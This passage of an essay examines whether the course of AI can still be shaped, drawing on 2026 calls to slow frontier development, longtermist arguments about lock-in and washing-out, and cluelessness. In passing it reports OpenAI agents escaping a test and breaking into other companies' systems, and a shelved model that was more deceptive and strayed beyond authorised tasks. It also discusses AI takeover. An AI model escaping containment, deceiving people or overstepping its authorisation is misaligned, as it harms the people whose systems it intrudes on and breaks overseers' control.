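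I think the doubts about foresight are serious but affect some decisions much more than others. One of Nielsen's examples is flame-retardant building materials, which we can see are a good idea without predicting the next century. The further off a technology is, the less anyone can know about the best order of development. Nielsen advises continually checking, with help from people who disagree with one another, whether work meant to reduce risk still does.

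### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow AI development. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Senior executives were among those who signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By early August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Willison, 2026).

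The statement was a request to prepare for future coordination, and it didn't yet call for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and strongly supported the statement, stressed this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement delayed nothing by itself, but it shows that many of the people building the technology didn't regard its speed as inevitable. They were worried about competitive pressure and asked for help because they didn't think one company could remove it alone.

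A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training its models.

In September, Amodei (2026) himself argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The delay is meant to narrow the gap between the two, which is the reasoning behind differential development. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

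On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for a law that would require companies to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them. After training a model more capable than any before it, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI altogether "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

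Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of the speed limit without waiting for a law. For the first 14 days after training such a model, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could get longer. The company has delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

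The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is absurdly little. In September, he compared AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now says 85 would have been closer. He supposes, optimistically, that once AI was improving itself, it would take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days. Under the proposed law, the total would be 360 to 540 days, which is long enough to find and fix some problems, but only if every leading company has to wait.

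On the other hand, the wait doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its shares rose by about 8 per cent on the morning of the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if a short delay were sure to ruin the company, its shares would hardly have risen when it announced one.

The law has less support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). The term refers to rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because a company as large as Anthropic can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. But a wait that applies only to frontier models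 would mostly hold back the leading companies.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a related worry from the opposite direction. He wants much more regulation and thinks AI's future isn't inevitable, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself, especially with the leading company in charge. His objection and Sacks's are both about who would decide whether to slow AI, which matters only if slowing it is possible.

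OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November.

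Customers therefore waited about a month longer for a new model. If GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than the model it replaced, OpenAI also changed the direction of its technology a little, because people are now using a better-behaved system than they would have been. If it isn't, OpenAI only delayed the release. Shelving a model keeps it from the public, but the company can still use it internally, including for research on the next one. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to that internal use and not to public release.

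Nobody involved in these three efforts was trying to prevent advanced AI, so the efforts can't show whether prevention is possible. They do show that companies competing fiercely can hold back for a few weeks without falling behind, which Barnett and colleagues never denied. It would be stronger evidence against their theory if the leading companies and governments all agreed to wait for several years and kept to that agreement.

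## Can choices made now have effects that last?

Even if the leading AI companies and governments agreed to wait several years, people living a thousand years from now might be no better off. By then somebody might have undone the benefit, or the same benefit might have arrived anyway. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) call a general version of this worry the "washing-out hypothesis". The hypothesis is that the expected difference between the effects of two actions shrinks so quickly over time that most of what is at stake lies in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill reject it for some of the most important decisions, because they think the effects on the far future matter most.

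The hypothesis concerns only differences that people could have foreseen. If you hold up traffic for a minute, some couples will get home a minute later and may conceive different children, who will have descendants of their own. The consequences never fade, but you had no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad.

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The wind rolls the ball back and forth, so a small push soon stops affecting where it is. But if the ball falls into a hole, it stays there. They call this a persistent state, and a push that changes which hole the ball falls into has a lasting effect.

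Human extinction is their clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. They suppose that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, which gives an expected 100 trillion future people. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system could cut this century's risk of extinction by an asteroid from one in a million to one in two million. In expectation, that would be equivalent to saving 50 million lives, at $400 each.

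Many people who think the effects of our choices disappear in the long run make an exception for extinction. They think we can affect whether a civilisation exists in the far future, but can't predictably affect how good it is.

### Is extinction really an exception?

MacAskill argues against this combination of views in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there would be around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

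How bad extinction would be depends on how human civilisation compares with whatever might follow it. If each of the two kinds of replacement has a 50 per cent chance of appearing, the chance that neither does is only a quarter. Someone who thinks the replacements would be as good as we are, on average, should then value preventing extinction about 75 per cent less. These probabilities are guesses, though. If minds like ours hardly ever evolve, as one explanation of the Great Filter implies, preventing extinction keeps most of its special importance.

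AI takeover is a harder case for anyone who makes an exception only for extinction. An AI that seized power would probably build its own civilisation, so the far future wouldn't be empty. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must think the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one and stay worse. MacAskill asks why we can make that judgement but can't judge whether the far future would go better if the United States or China came to dominate the world this century.

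A sceptic can argue that human societies resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI civilisation. MacAskill replies that futures under human control could still differ enormously in value. The sceptic might still be confident that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one without knowing which of two countries would shape a better future, just as you can know that a hurricane is worse than drizzle without knowing which of two drizzly days will be wetter. But a sceptic who fears AI takeover for its long-run effects can't also hold that extinction is the only event with lasting effects.

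### A model with two kinds of society

A simple model shows when a difference washes out. Suppose that a society is either good or bad, and that in each century it has a 10 per cent chance of switching from one to the other. Compare a society that starts good with one that starts bad. After a century, the first has a 90 per cent chance of being good and the second has a 10 per cent chance, so the difference is 80 percentage points. After two centuries, the chances are 82 and 18 per cent, and the difference is 64 points. Each century multiplies the difference by

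1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8

After ten centuries, about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) of the difference is left. The difference fades even though each kind of society lasts a thousand years on average.

Now suppose that societies stop switching after three centuries. By then, 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the original difference is left, and it never shrinks further.

Finally, suppose there is a single endpoint, so that good societies never turn bad but bad ones still have a 10 per cent chance of turning good each century. Every society eventually ends up good, and the difference between starting good and starting bad shrinks by 10 per cent each century towards zero.

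| Centuries from now | Difference left if switching continues | If switching stops after three centuries | If every society ends up good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% | 73% |
| 10 | 11% | 51% | 35% |
| 20 | 1% | 51% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 51% | 0.5% |
| Extra good centuries in total | 5 | No limit | 10 |

With a single endpoint, a good start adds ten good centuries on average, because a bad society takes that long to turn good. Those centuries matter to the people who live in them, but they are part of the route, like the 100 units that separated route A from route B. Over the next million years, a good start adds about 5,100 good centuries if the switching stops after three centuries, but only five if it continues.

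A difference lasts only if bad societies are stable as well as good ones. If good societies have a 1 per cent chance of turning bad each century and bad ones have a 19 per cent chance of turning good, the difference in their chances of being good later shrinks by 20 per cent each century. Even a reform that hardly anyone would ever reverse can quickly stop making a difference if somebody else would soon have introduced it anyway.

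### How slowly must a difference fade?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney asks how slowly a difference must fade to be worth making. He imagines a charity with a million dollars. It could fund public health in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, or it could fund research on pandemics, in the hope of raising the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

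Later events could wipe out the benefit of the research. A catastrophe might destroy a civilisation that had survived until then, or a new civilisation might arise where ours had died out. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events", and counts both kinds together, just as the two-state model counts switches in both directions. If they happen at a rate of *r* a year, the share of the difference left after *t* years is

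e^(−*rt*)

The two-state model's factor of 0.8 a century corresponds to an *r* of about 0.0022.

Tarsney chooses cautious figures for almost everything else. He assumes, for example, that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that period by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If people then spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the research does more good than the health spending only if *r* is below about 0.000135, which means that the difference shrinks by no more than about 1.3 per cent a century. In the two-state model, it shrinks by 20 per cent a century.

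If people never leave the Earth, the condition is much stricter. Take the value of the health spending as one unit. Tarsney estimates that human life on Earth is worth 600,000 units a year, so the expected benefit of the research is roughly

(2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000) / *r* = 0.000000012 / *r*

This is more than one unit only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or about one nullifying event in 80 million years. But that limit depends heavily on the cautious figures. If the money raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and humanity came to produce a hundred times as much value as it does today, *r* could be as high as 0.006. Even a difference that faded as quickly as the one in the two-state model would then be worth making.

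Nobody knows what *r* is, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for acting. Suppose a difference is equally likely to shrink by 20 per cent a century or by 1 per cent. After fifty centuries, almost nothing is left in the first case and 61 per cent in the second, so the average is about 30 per cent. Tarsney considers a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is then no more than one in a million. These chances are enough to make the research about 47 times as valuable as the health spending. But most of this value comes from a one-in-a-million possibility, and many people doubt that such remote possibilities should determine how we spend money.

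Tarsney suspects that *r* is higher for reforms to institutions and values than for extinction. Later generations can undo a reform fairly easily, or achieve it themselves if we fail. MacAskill thinks that new technology could make such changes much harder to reverse.

### What lock-in means

Political and moral differences can last only if something stops the switching or drastically slows it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call this lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in*, a report that MacAskill draws on. By their definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards.

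On this definition, a locked-in world can keep changing. Suppose that the first country to build an obedient superintelligence will dominate the world. Its form of government might change many times, but its victory could still rule out most of the futures that would have followed if another country had won. Finnveden and colleagues pay particular attention to global value lock-in, after which all powerful people or machines hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

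MacAskill prefers this to defining lock-in as a state that nobody could leave. An all-powerful ruler could repeal a law at any time, but the law may last forever if the ruler never wants to repeal it. Lock-in is also a matter of degree. If the chance of switching in the two-state model fell from 10 per cent a century to 0.01 per cent, 82 per cent of any difference would remain after 100,000 years.

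### What could stop the switching?

MacAskill argues that past change doesn't show societies will always keep changing, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. His 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, used a similar comparison with molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes his claim that history follows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". Comparisons can't show that there are stable states that societies could settle into, so the argument depends on whether new technology would remove the usual causes of change.

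Written rules depend on later people to interpret and enforce them. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill describes how AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, could take over that job. A dominant government would write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it. The government would give the AGI authority over robot soldiers and police, and store copies of it in several places. As the machines in service learned and changed, the government could reload an original copy to check that their aims had not changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two rival powers could enforce a permanent treaty in a similar way, provided each could verify what the other's machines would do.

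Death is another cause of change. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with more copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. Medicine that prevented ageing could also keep the same people in power for a very long time.

Even without immortal rulers, values could persist if people could design their successors. Most future minds may be AIs, whose preferences will be chosen by their makers, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator wouldn't need secret police if the designers had made every citizen love the regime. Values could persist this way in a free society too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in the same way,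 parents could end moral progress by making sure their children agreed with them.

People might also edit their own minds. A religious believer could make his faith immune to any evidence. Someone else could give himself a desire to obey a particular teacher and a desire to keep it, and would then not want to reverse the change. MacAskill worries about this most when the people who do it will hold power for a very long time.

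The other mechanisms remove outside shocks. If Bostrom's completion conjecture is true, there may eventually be nothing important left to invent, so no new weapon or machine could overturn the balance of power. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid mistakes and prepare for floods and diseases. An endpoint of capability could therefore help make a political order permanent, though it wouldn't determine which one.

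Rivals have also caused change, and a singleton would have no rivals. MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might think carefully about values or give up power. But he thinks this is less likely under a dictator than under other governments, because a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees. He also thinks the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

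Even without a single ruler, change could slow down if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody else. MacAskill thinks this may be true of star systems. If so, the first owner of a star could keep it indefinitely, and the rule for sharing out the stars might permanently settle who holds power. A first-come rule would give most of them to whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would give most of them to whoever was richest. People might have to choose a rule soon after AI transforms industry. According to MacAskill, minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

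### How ten years could become forever

A government wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. Suppose it can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. It uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. Ten such stages, each twice as long as the one before, would total 10,230 years. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and concludes that the point of no return might come well before anyone has the means to control the distant future.

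Whether the government lasts forever depends on how quickly its risk of failure falls. If it has a 10 per cent chance of failing in every stage, it is bound to fail eventually. It would have a 35 per cent chance of completing ten stages and a 12 per cent chance of completing twenty, which would take more than ten million years. But if the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each stage, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never failing.

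People in power have often tried to make their values last. In 1209, Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Such attempts can also have good motives, since someone who values democracy has a reason to make sure that fascists never take over. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have made their values last, if the United States builds superintelligence first and then uses it to enforce institutions based on their liberal ideas.

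MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. Variance measures how widely the possibilities are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 100 or 0, with even odds. If events this century are equally likely to raise the chance of the good future to 79 per cent or lower it to 21 per cent, they will remove about a third of the variance. In this example, the future is still far from settled in 2100.

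The estimate is a judgement, not a calculation. It relies heavily on AGI arriving this century, and MacAskill cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave this a 90 per cent chance, with a 77 per cent chance by 2045. It also doesn't measure how much anyone can control, since the variance would fall just as far if chance settled everything.

### Could a locked-in world come loose?

Some people who take lock-in seriously are unsure how strong the case for it is. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point of his argument that this could be the most important century, and describes his own discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

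In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Robin Hanson objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age as people do, but it still "rots".

The stored copies of the AGI are a partial answer, since they could be used to restore the original, while a firm cannot bring back its founder. The copies could be very safe. If each of five had an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed before the next check, the chance of losing all five would be one in ten billion.

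But an AGI that keeps its goals perfectly may still have to decide what they mean in a situation nobody foresaw. Madison and Hamilton both defended the American constitution in print, yet by 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. Even if we could consult them today, they might not settle much. If the original AGI never learned anything new, it might apply old rules absurdly, but if it did learn, its understanding of the rules could change, much as Taylor argued that values change with a mind's picture of the world. This drift might still count as lock-in if the rules stayed within a narrow range, but it makes a permanent constitution less predictable than MacAskill's description suggests.

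Hanson also doubts that anyone will be able to impose one set of values on the world, unless a single AI improves much faster than everyone else. He expects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with expanding aliens in about a billion years. If he is right about the aliens, lock-in wouldn't last forever, but a billion years of good or bad government would still matter enormously.

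Distance could break a ruler's control much sooner. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a ruler at one edge could wait 200,000 years for a reply from the other. The ruler could send the same AGI everywhere, but could do little if one changed its aims on the far side of the galaxy. Strong defence would make this worse, because a star system that can repel foreign invaders can also resist its own government. In that case, two of the mechanisms would work against each other, since easier defence makes power harder to concentrate.

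Strong defence would also limit what a rebellion could achieve. If a million colonies each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of rebelling, the chance that at least one did would be 63 per cent. But if no rebel colony could conquer its neighbours, the others could stay as they were. Distance is therefore a stronger argument against permanent central control than against a permanent division of the stars.

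### Lasting, but for better or worse?

For an action to matter in MacAskill's sense, its effects must last and must also predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. He offers less support for the claim that actions can meet the second condition than for the claim that effects could last. A sadistic dictatorship that lasted a million years is an easy case, but most others are harder. Immortality would keep wise rulers in power as well as tyrants, and MacAskill leaves open whether permanently strong defence would be good or bad overall.

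Tarsney thinks we mainly lack the knowledge to improve the far future, not the power. He imagines someone with otherwise ordinary human abilities who knows the exact probability of every consequence of every action. That person could almost certainly improve the far future by writing a book that tells important people what to do, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it.

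Trying to prevent lock-in could end up causing it. In his 2022 book, MacAskill suggested that humanity might spend centuries debating what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He recognised the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions to stop others from locking in their values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries could itself lock values in. He would rather let values compete, but MacAskill fears that the societies with the greatest military power would win.

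In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that people shouldn't lock in their present idea of a perfect world, because nobody knows enough about the best future to aim directly at it and any hidden mistakes could become permanent. An alternative is to make mistakes easier to correct. In the two-state model, this would mean making bad societies more likely to turn good without making good ones any less stable. If good societies never turned bad, every society would end up good, and it would be a good thing that the effects of a bad start washed out.

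### An endpoint that earlier choices selected

A locked-in world would be a fixed endpoint, either in its political order or in its values. Someone born into it might be unable to change how it turned out. But that outcome would not always have been inevitable if people centuries earlier could have created a different world that was just as hard to change.

History could settle into a stable state and still have had more than one possible endpoint, just as a marble in a bowl with several low points could come to rest in any of them. So unless all advanced minds would converge on the same values, the choice of who takes power could matter for as long as civilisation lasts.

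How much a choice matters also depends on when people make it. Suppose again that switching in the two-state model stops after three centuries. If someone turns a bad society into a good one today, 51 per cent of the difference is permanent. That share rises to 64 per cent if they do so a century from now, and to 80 per cent if they do so in two centuries. After three centuries, nobody can turn a bad society into a good one.

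This gives people some reason to wait. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could put money into a fund and spend it when a good enough opportunity arises. But waiting is risky if nobody knows when the switching will stop. If MacAskill is right about escape velocity, the last chance to prevent a regime from becoming permanent could come while the regime still seems likely to last only ten years.

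## Does uncertainty about AI leave room to shape the outcome?

Nobody knows whether the future has one stable endpoint or several, or how long people have left to choose between them. One reply to the fatalist treats this ignorance as a reason to act. Imagine a miner trapped underground who doesn't know whether anyone is listening at the surface. Tapping on a pipe costs her a little strength. If nobody is there, she loses hardly anything, and if somebody is, the tapping may save her life. So she should tap, even if she thinks she is probably alone. The argument about the future has the same form:

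1. We don't know that the outcome is fixed.
2. If it is fixed, trying to change it costs us only the effort.
3. If it is open, trying to change it could make an enormous difference.
4. So we should decide mainly by what our actions would do if it is open.

This is a good argument as long as trying is likely to help. Like Yudkowsky's cancelling step, it leaves out the possibilities in which every option turns out equally well, and it can go wrong in the same way, by also leaving out one in which the effort does harm. The miner can be fairly sure that tapping won't bring the roof down, but people who try to steer the development of AI can't be as sure that they won't make things worse.

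### The sealed envelope

You can be unsure of something you have no power over. Suppose a hospital has posted your test results. You might think good and bad news equally likely, but the result is already settled, and nothing you do on the way to the letterbox will change it. You can also be sure of something that is entirely up to you. It was easy to predict that Bostrom's traveller would arrive, although she could have turned back.

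The future could be fixed even if we can't predict it, but people often assume that uncertainty leaves room to shape the outcome. Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, for example, shows that we can't fully predict the future of technology, but not that we can change it.

In September 1998, two months before Bostrom and Yudkowsky's exchange, the Extropians discussed how much anyone could know about the Singularity. Finney (1998) compared humans trying to understand superhuman minds to insects trying to understand humans. A butterfly knows nothing about our thoughts but is good at avoiding us, so humans might also get a few simple predictions right. Vinge wrote that the form of the world after such minds arrive was "not at all specified or restricted". He thought a very sudden Singularity was the most likely outcome, and the second most likely was no Singularity,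 because people would never learn to manage complicated software. Another member, Mitchell Porter, said he had determined what would happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

Porter's coin fairly represented how little anyone knew. But both the coin and Vinge's ranking are compatible with a future that was already settled in 1998. Evidence that the future was open has to come from elsewhere, such as the states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes, or the one flask in twelve where bacteria evolved the ability to eat citrate.

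Even that evidence needs careful interpretation, because an outcome can be undetermined and still be beyond our influence. Whether a particular radioactive atom decays today may be pure chance, and nobody can do anything about it. The bacteria's history could have gone differently, but no bacterium could choose how it went. The argument works only if the outcome depends on something people can decide.

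### What acting is worth

Let *q* be the probability that the outcome is open in this sense. If it is open, suppose that some action would raise the chance of a good outcome by *D*, and that a good outcome is worth *V* more than a bad one. The action costs *c* whether the outcome is open or not. The expected gain from acting is then

*qDV* − *c*

Suppose you think there is only a 20 per cent chance that the outcome is open. The action would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, the stakes are 1,000,000 and the cost is 50. The expected gain is

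(0.2 × 0.001 × 1,000,000) − 50 = 150

So acting is worthwhile even if you are 80 per cent sure that the outcome is fixed. With these figures, it is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 0.05, which means that not acting makes sense only if you are at least 95 per cent sure.

So far, the action can only help. Now suppose that it has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing an equal amount of harm. The harm cancels two-thirds of the expected benefit, which leaves

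(0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.001 × 1,000,000) − 50 = −10

The action is no longer worth its cost, although you still think it more likely to help than to harm. Here is the expected gain for other combinations:

| Chance that the action helps | Outcome 5% likely to be open | 20% likely | Certainly open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 150 | 950 |
| 75% | −25 | 50 | 450 |
| 60% | −40 | −10 | 150 |
| 50% | −50 | −50 | −50 |
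| 40% | −60 | −90 | −250 |

In the top three rows, the more open the outcome is, the better it is to act. In the fourth row, openness makes no difference, and in the last row it makes acting a worse choice. Doubting that the outcome is fixed therefore gives you a reason to act only if you have some idea how your action will change the outcome.

The formula undervalues some actions. It gives no value to an action when the outcome is fixed, but the action might still make the journey better, as choosing route A over route B did. A single *q* also hides the differences between kinds of endpoint. Someone who agrees with Barnett and colleagues about automation might think there is only a 5 per cent chance of preventing machines from doing nearly every job, but a 50 per cent chance that people can still influence who will own the machines. That person could have good reason to ignore the first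 question and work hard on the second.

### When we can't tell which way an action will push

Philosophers call this trouble with direction "cluelessness". In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road, which affects which people are born, as holding up traffic does. The unforeseen good and bad effects don't generally come close to cancelling out. Similarly, if you toss a coin repeatedly and step left or right each time, you will be on average about 8 steps from where you started after 100 tosses, and about 80 steps away after 10,000. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that any act will turn out better than the alternative.

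She doesn't think this should stop you from helping the old lady. Helping her might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might leaving her at the kerb, and you have no more reason to expect one than the other. If you give the two possibilities equal probabilities, they don't affect which act has the higher expected value, so the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit of getting her safely across.

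The philosopher James Lenman objects that having no reason to favour either of two possibilities doesn't entitle us to treat them as equally likely. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that its cover is a single colour. A rule of treating the possibilities as equally likely gives red a probability of a half if they are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller one if they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves accepts that the rule needs restrictions, but she thinks we would lose far too much by abandoning it altogether. Doctors rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials, since the statistics usually begin from an assumption that favours no particular answer.

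Greaves is more worried about another kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness, where we have reasons to think the unforeseen effects of one act would tend to be much better, other reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving money for bednets, which prevent children from dying of malaria. Saving children affects the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments about whether the world has too many people or too few. Foreign charity might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide good health care themselves. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments don't come in matching pairs, so we can't assume they balance.

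Much of what people do to influence AI could help or harm, and it is hard to tell which. In 2021, Greaves and colleagues gave OpenAI's work as an example of an effort to give advanced AI the right values. OpenAI has since helped develop methods that make models do more of what people want, but it has also made AI much more popular and given its rivals a reason to hurry. A donor who wanted a safer future in 2021 would have had good arguments both for and against supporting the company, and five years later it is still unclear which were stronger.

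Greaves explores the view that a reasonable person in this position has a whole range of probabilities, though she admits that it may be right simply to pick the most reasonable probabilities we can. Suppose you can only narrow the chance that your action helps to between 40 and 80 per cent. With *q* at 0.2 and the other figures as before, the expected gain is then anywhere from −90 to 70. A permissive rule allows anything that isn't worse than some alternative across the whole range, so you may either act or not, which gives you little guidance. A stricter rule allows an option only if no alternative is better anywhere in the range. It forbids both acting and not acting, so nobody can obey it.

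*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, even a simple case like helping the old lady needs a better defence than the one Greaves gives.

I think cluelessness is a stronger objection to some actions than to others. It takes little foresight to see that a company should be able to switch off its own models, but much more to judge which company should be in the lead.

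### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

When *V* is large enough, almost any action can look worthwhile. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants could cut by 0.001 per cent the chance of an AI catastrophe that would ruin the future. A £10,000 donation would then have a one in ten billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. With 100 trillion expected future people at stake, the donation would do as much good in expectation as saving 10,000 lives. The best health charities save about four lives for the same money.

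This also makes the conclusion depend heavily on whether the grants are more likely to help or to harm. If they had a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm, the donation would still be worth 2,000 lives. A 50.02 per cent chance of helping would be enough to match the health charity, but at 49.98 per cent the donation would do as much expected harm as the health charity does good. Nobody can estimate the chance to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, so a donor needs evidence that puts it clearly above a half.

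Some philosophers think the reasoning goes wrong well before this point. In a story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to use magic to give him an enormous number of extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can offer enough days to make up for it. Someone who always maximises expected value seems bound to hand over the wallet. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to let tiny probabilities of huge stakes determine a choice.

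One way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the chance of dying on a short car journey is roughly one in ten million, so a driver who followed this rule would never wear a seat belt, even though the risk over 20,000 journeys adds up to about 1 in 500. Another way is to cap how much value an outcome can have. But then, once the future was already very good, it would hardly matter whether a further trillion people lived well or in misery.

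Pascal also has no more reason to expect a huge reward from handing the mugger his wallet than from refusing, since some other magician might reward people who refuse. When an outcome is very improbable, we usually have very little evidence about which action would make it more likely.

Many people who study AI give the danger of advanced AI a substantial probability, so it isn't a Pascalian possibility. But the chance that one donor or one engineer changes the outcome may be tiny. A government or a leading company has a much larger *D*, and can often justify acting without appealing to astronomical numbers.

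### Control comes early and knowledge comes late

Waiting to learn more about AI can make it harder to shape. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so much a part of everyday life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Its members could not have been expected to plan for suburbs where households need a car to buy food.

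The Collingridge dilemma fits into the same calculation, since *D* falls over time while the chance of pushing in the right direction rises. In this invented example, *q*, *V* and *c* stay at 0.2, 1,000,000 and 50:

| When people act | Change in the chance of a good outcome | Chance that the action helps | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.001 | 60% | −10 |
| In 5 years | 0.0007 | 80% | 34 |
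| In 10 years | 0.0004 | 95% | 22 |
| In 15 years | 0.0001 | 100% | −30 |

The best time to shape the outcome of AI is while people know a fair amount and can still act on it, rather than in 15 years, when they will know exactly what they should have done.

With AI, knowledge may come even later. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of AI automating its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. People are still arguing in November about whether that threshold had been crossed by July, which leaves less time to respond than its designers intended.

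Waiting may not make AI easier to understand. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Collingridge assumed that as a technology matured, people would understand it better even as it became harder to control. If testers fall behind the systems they are testing, people could lose control of AI without understanding it any better.

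### What keeping options open is worth

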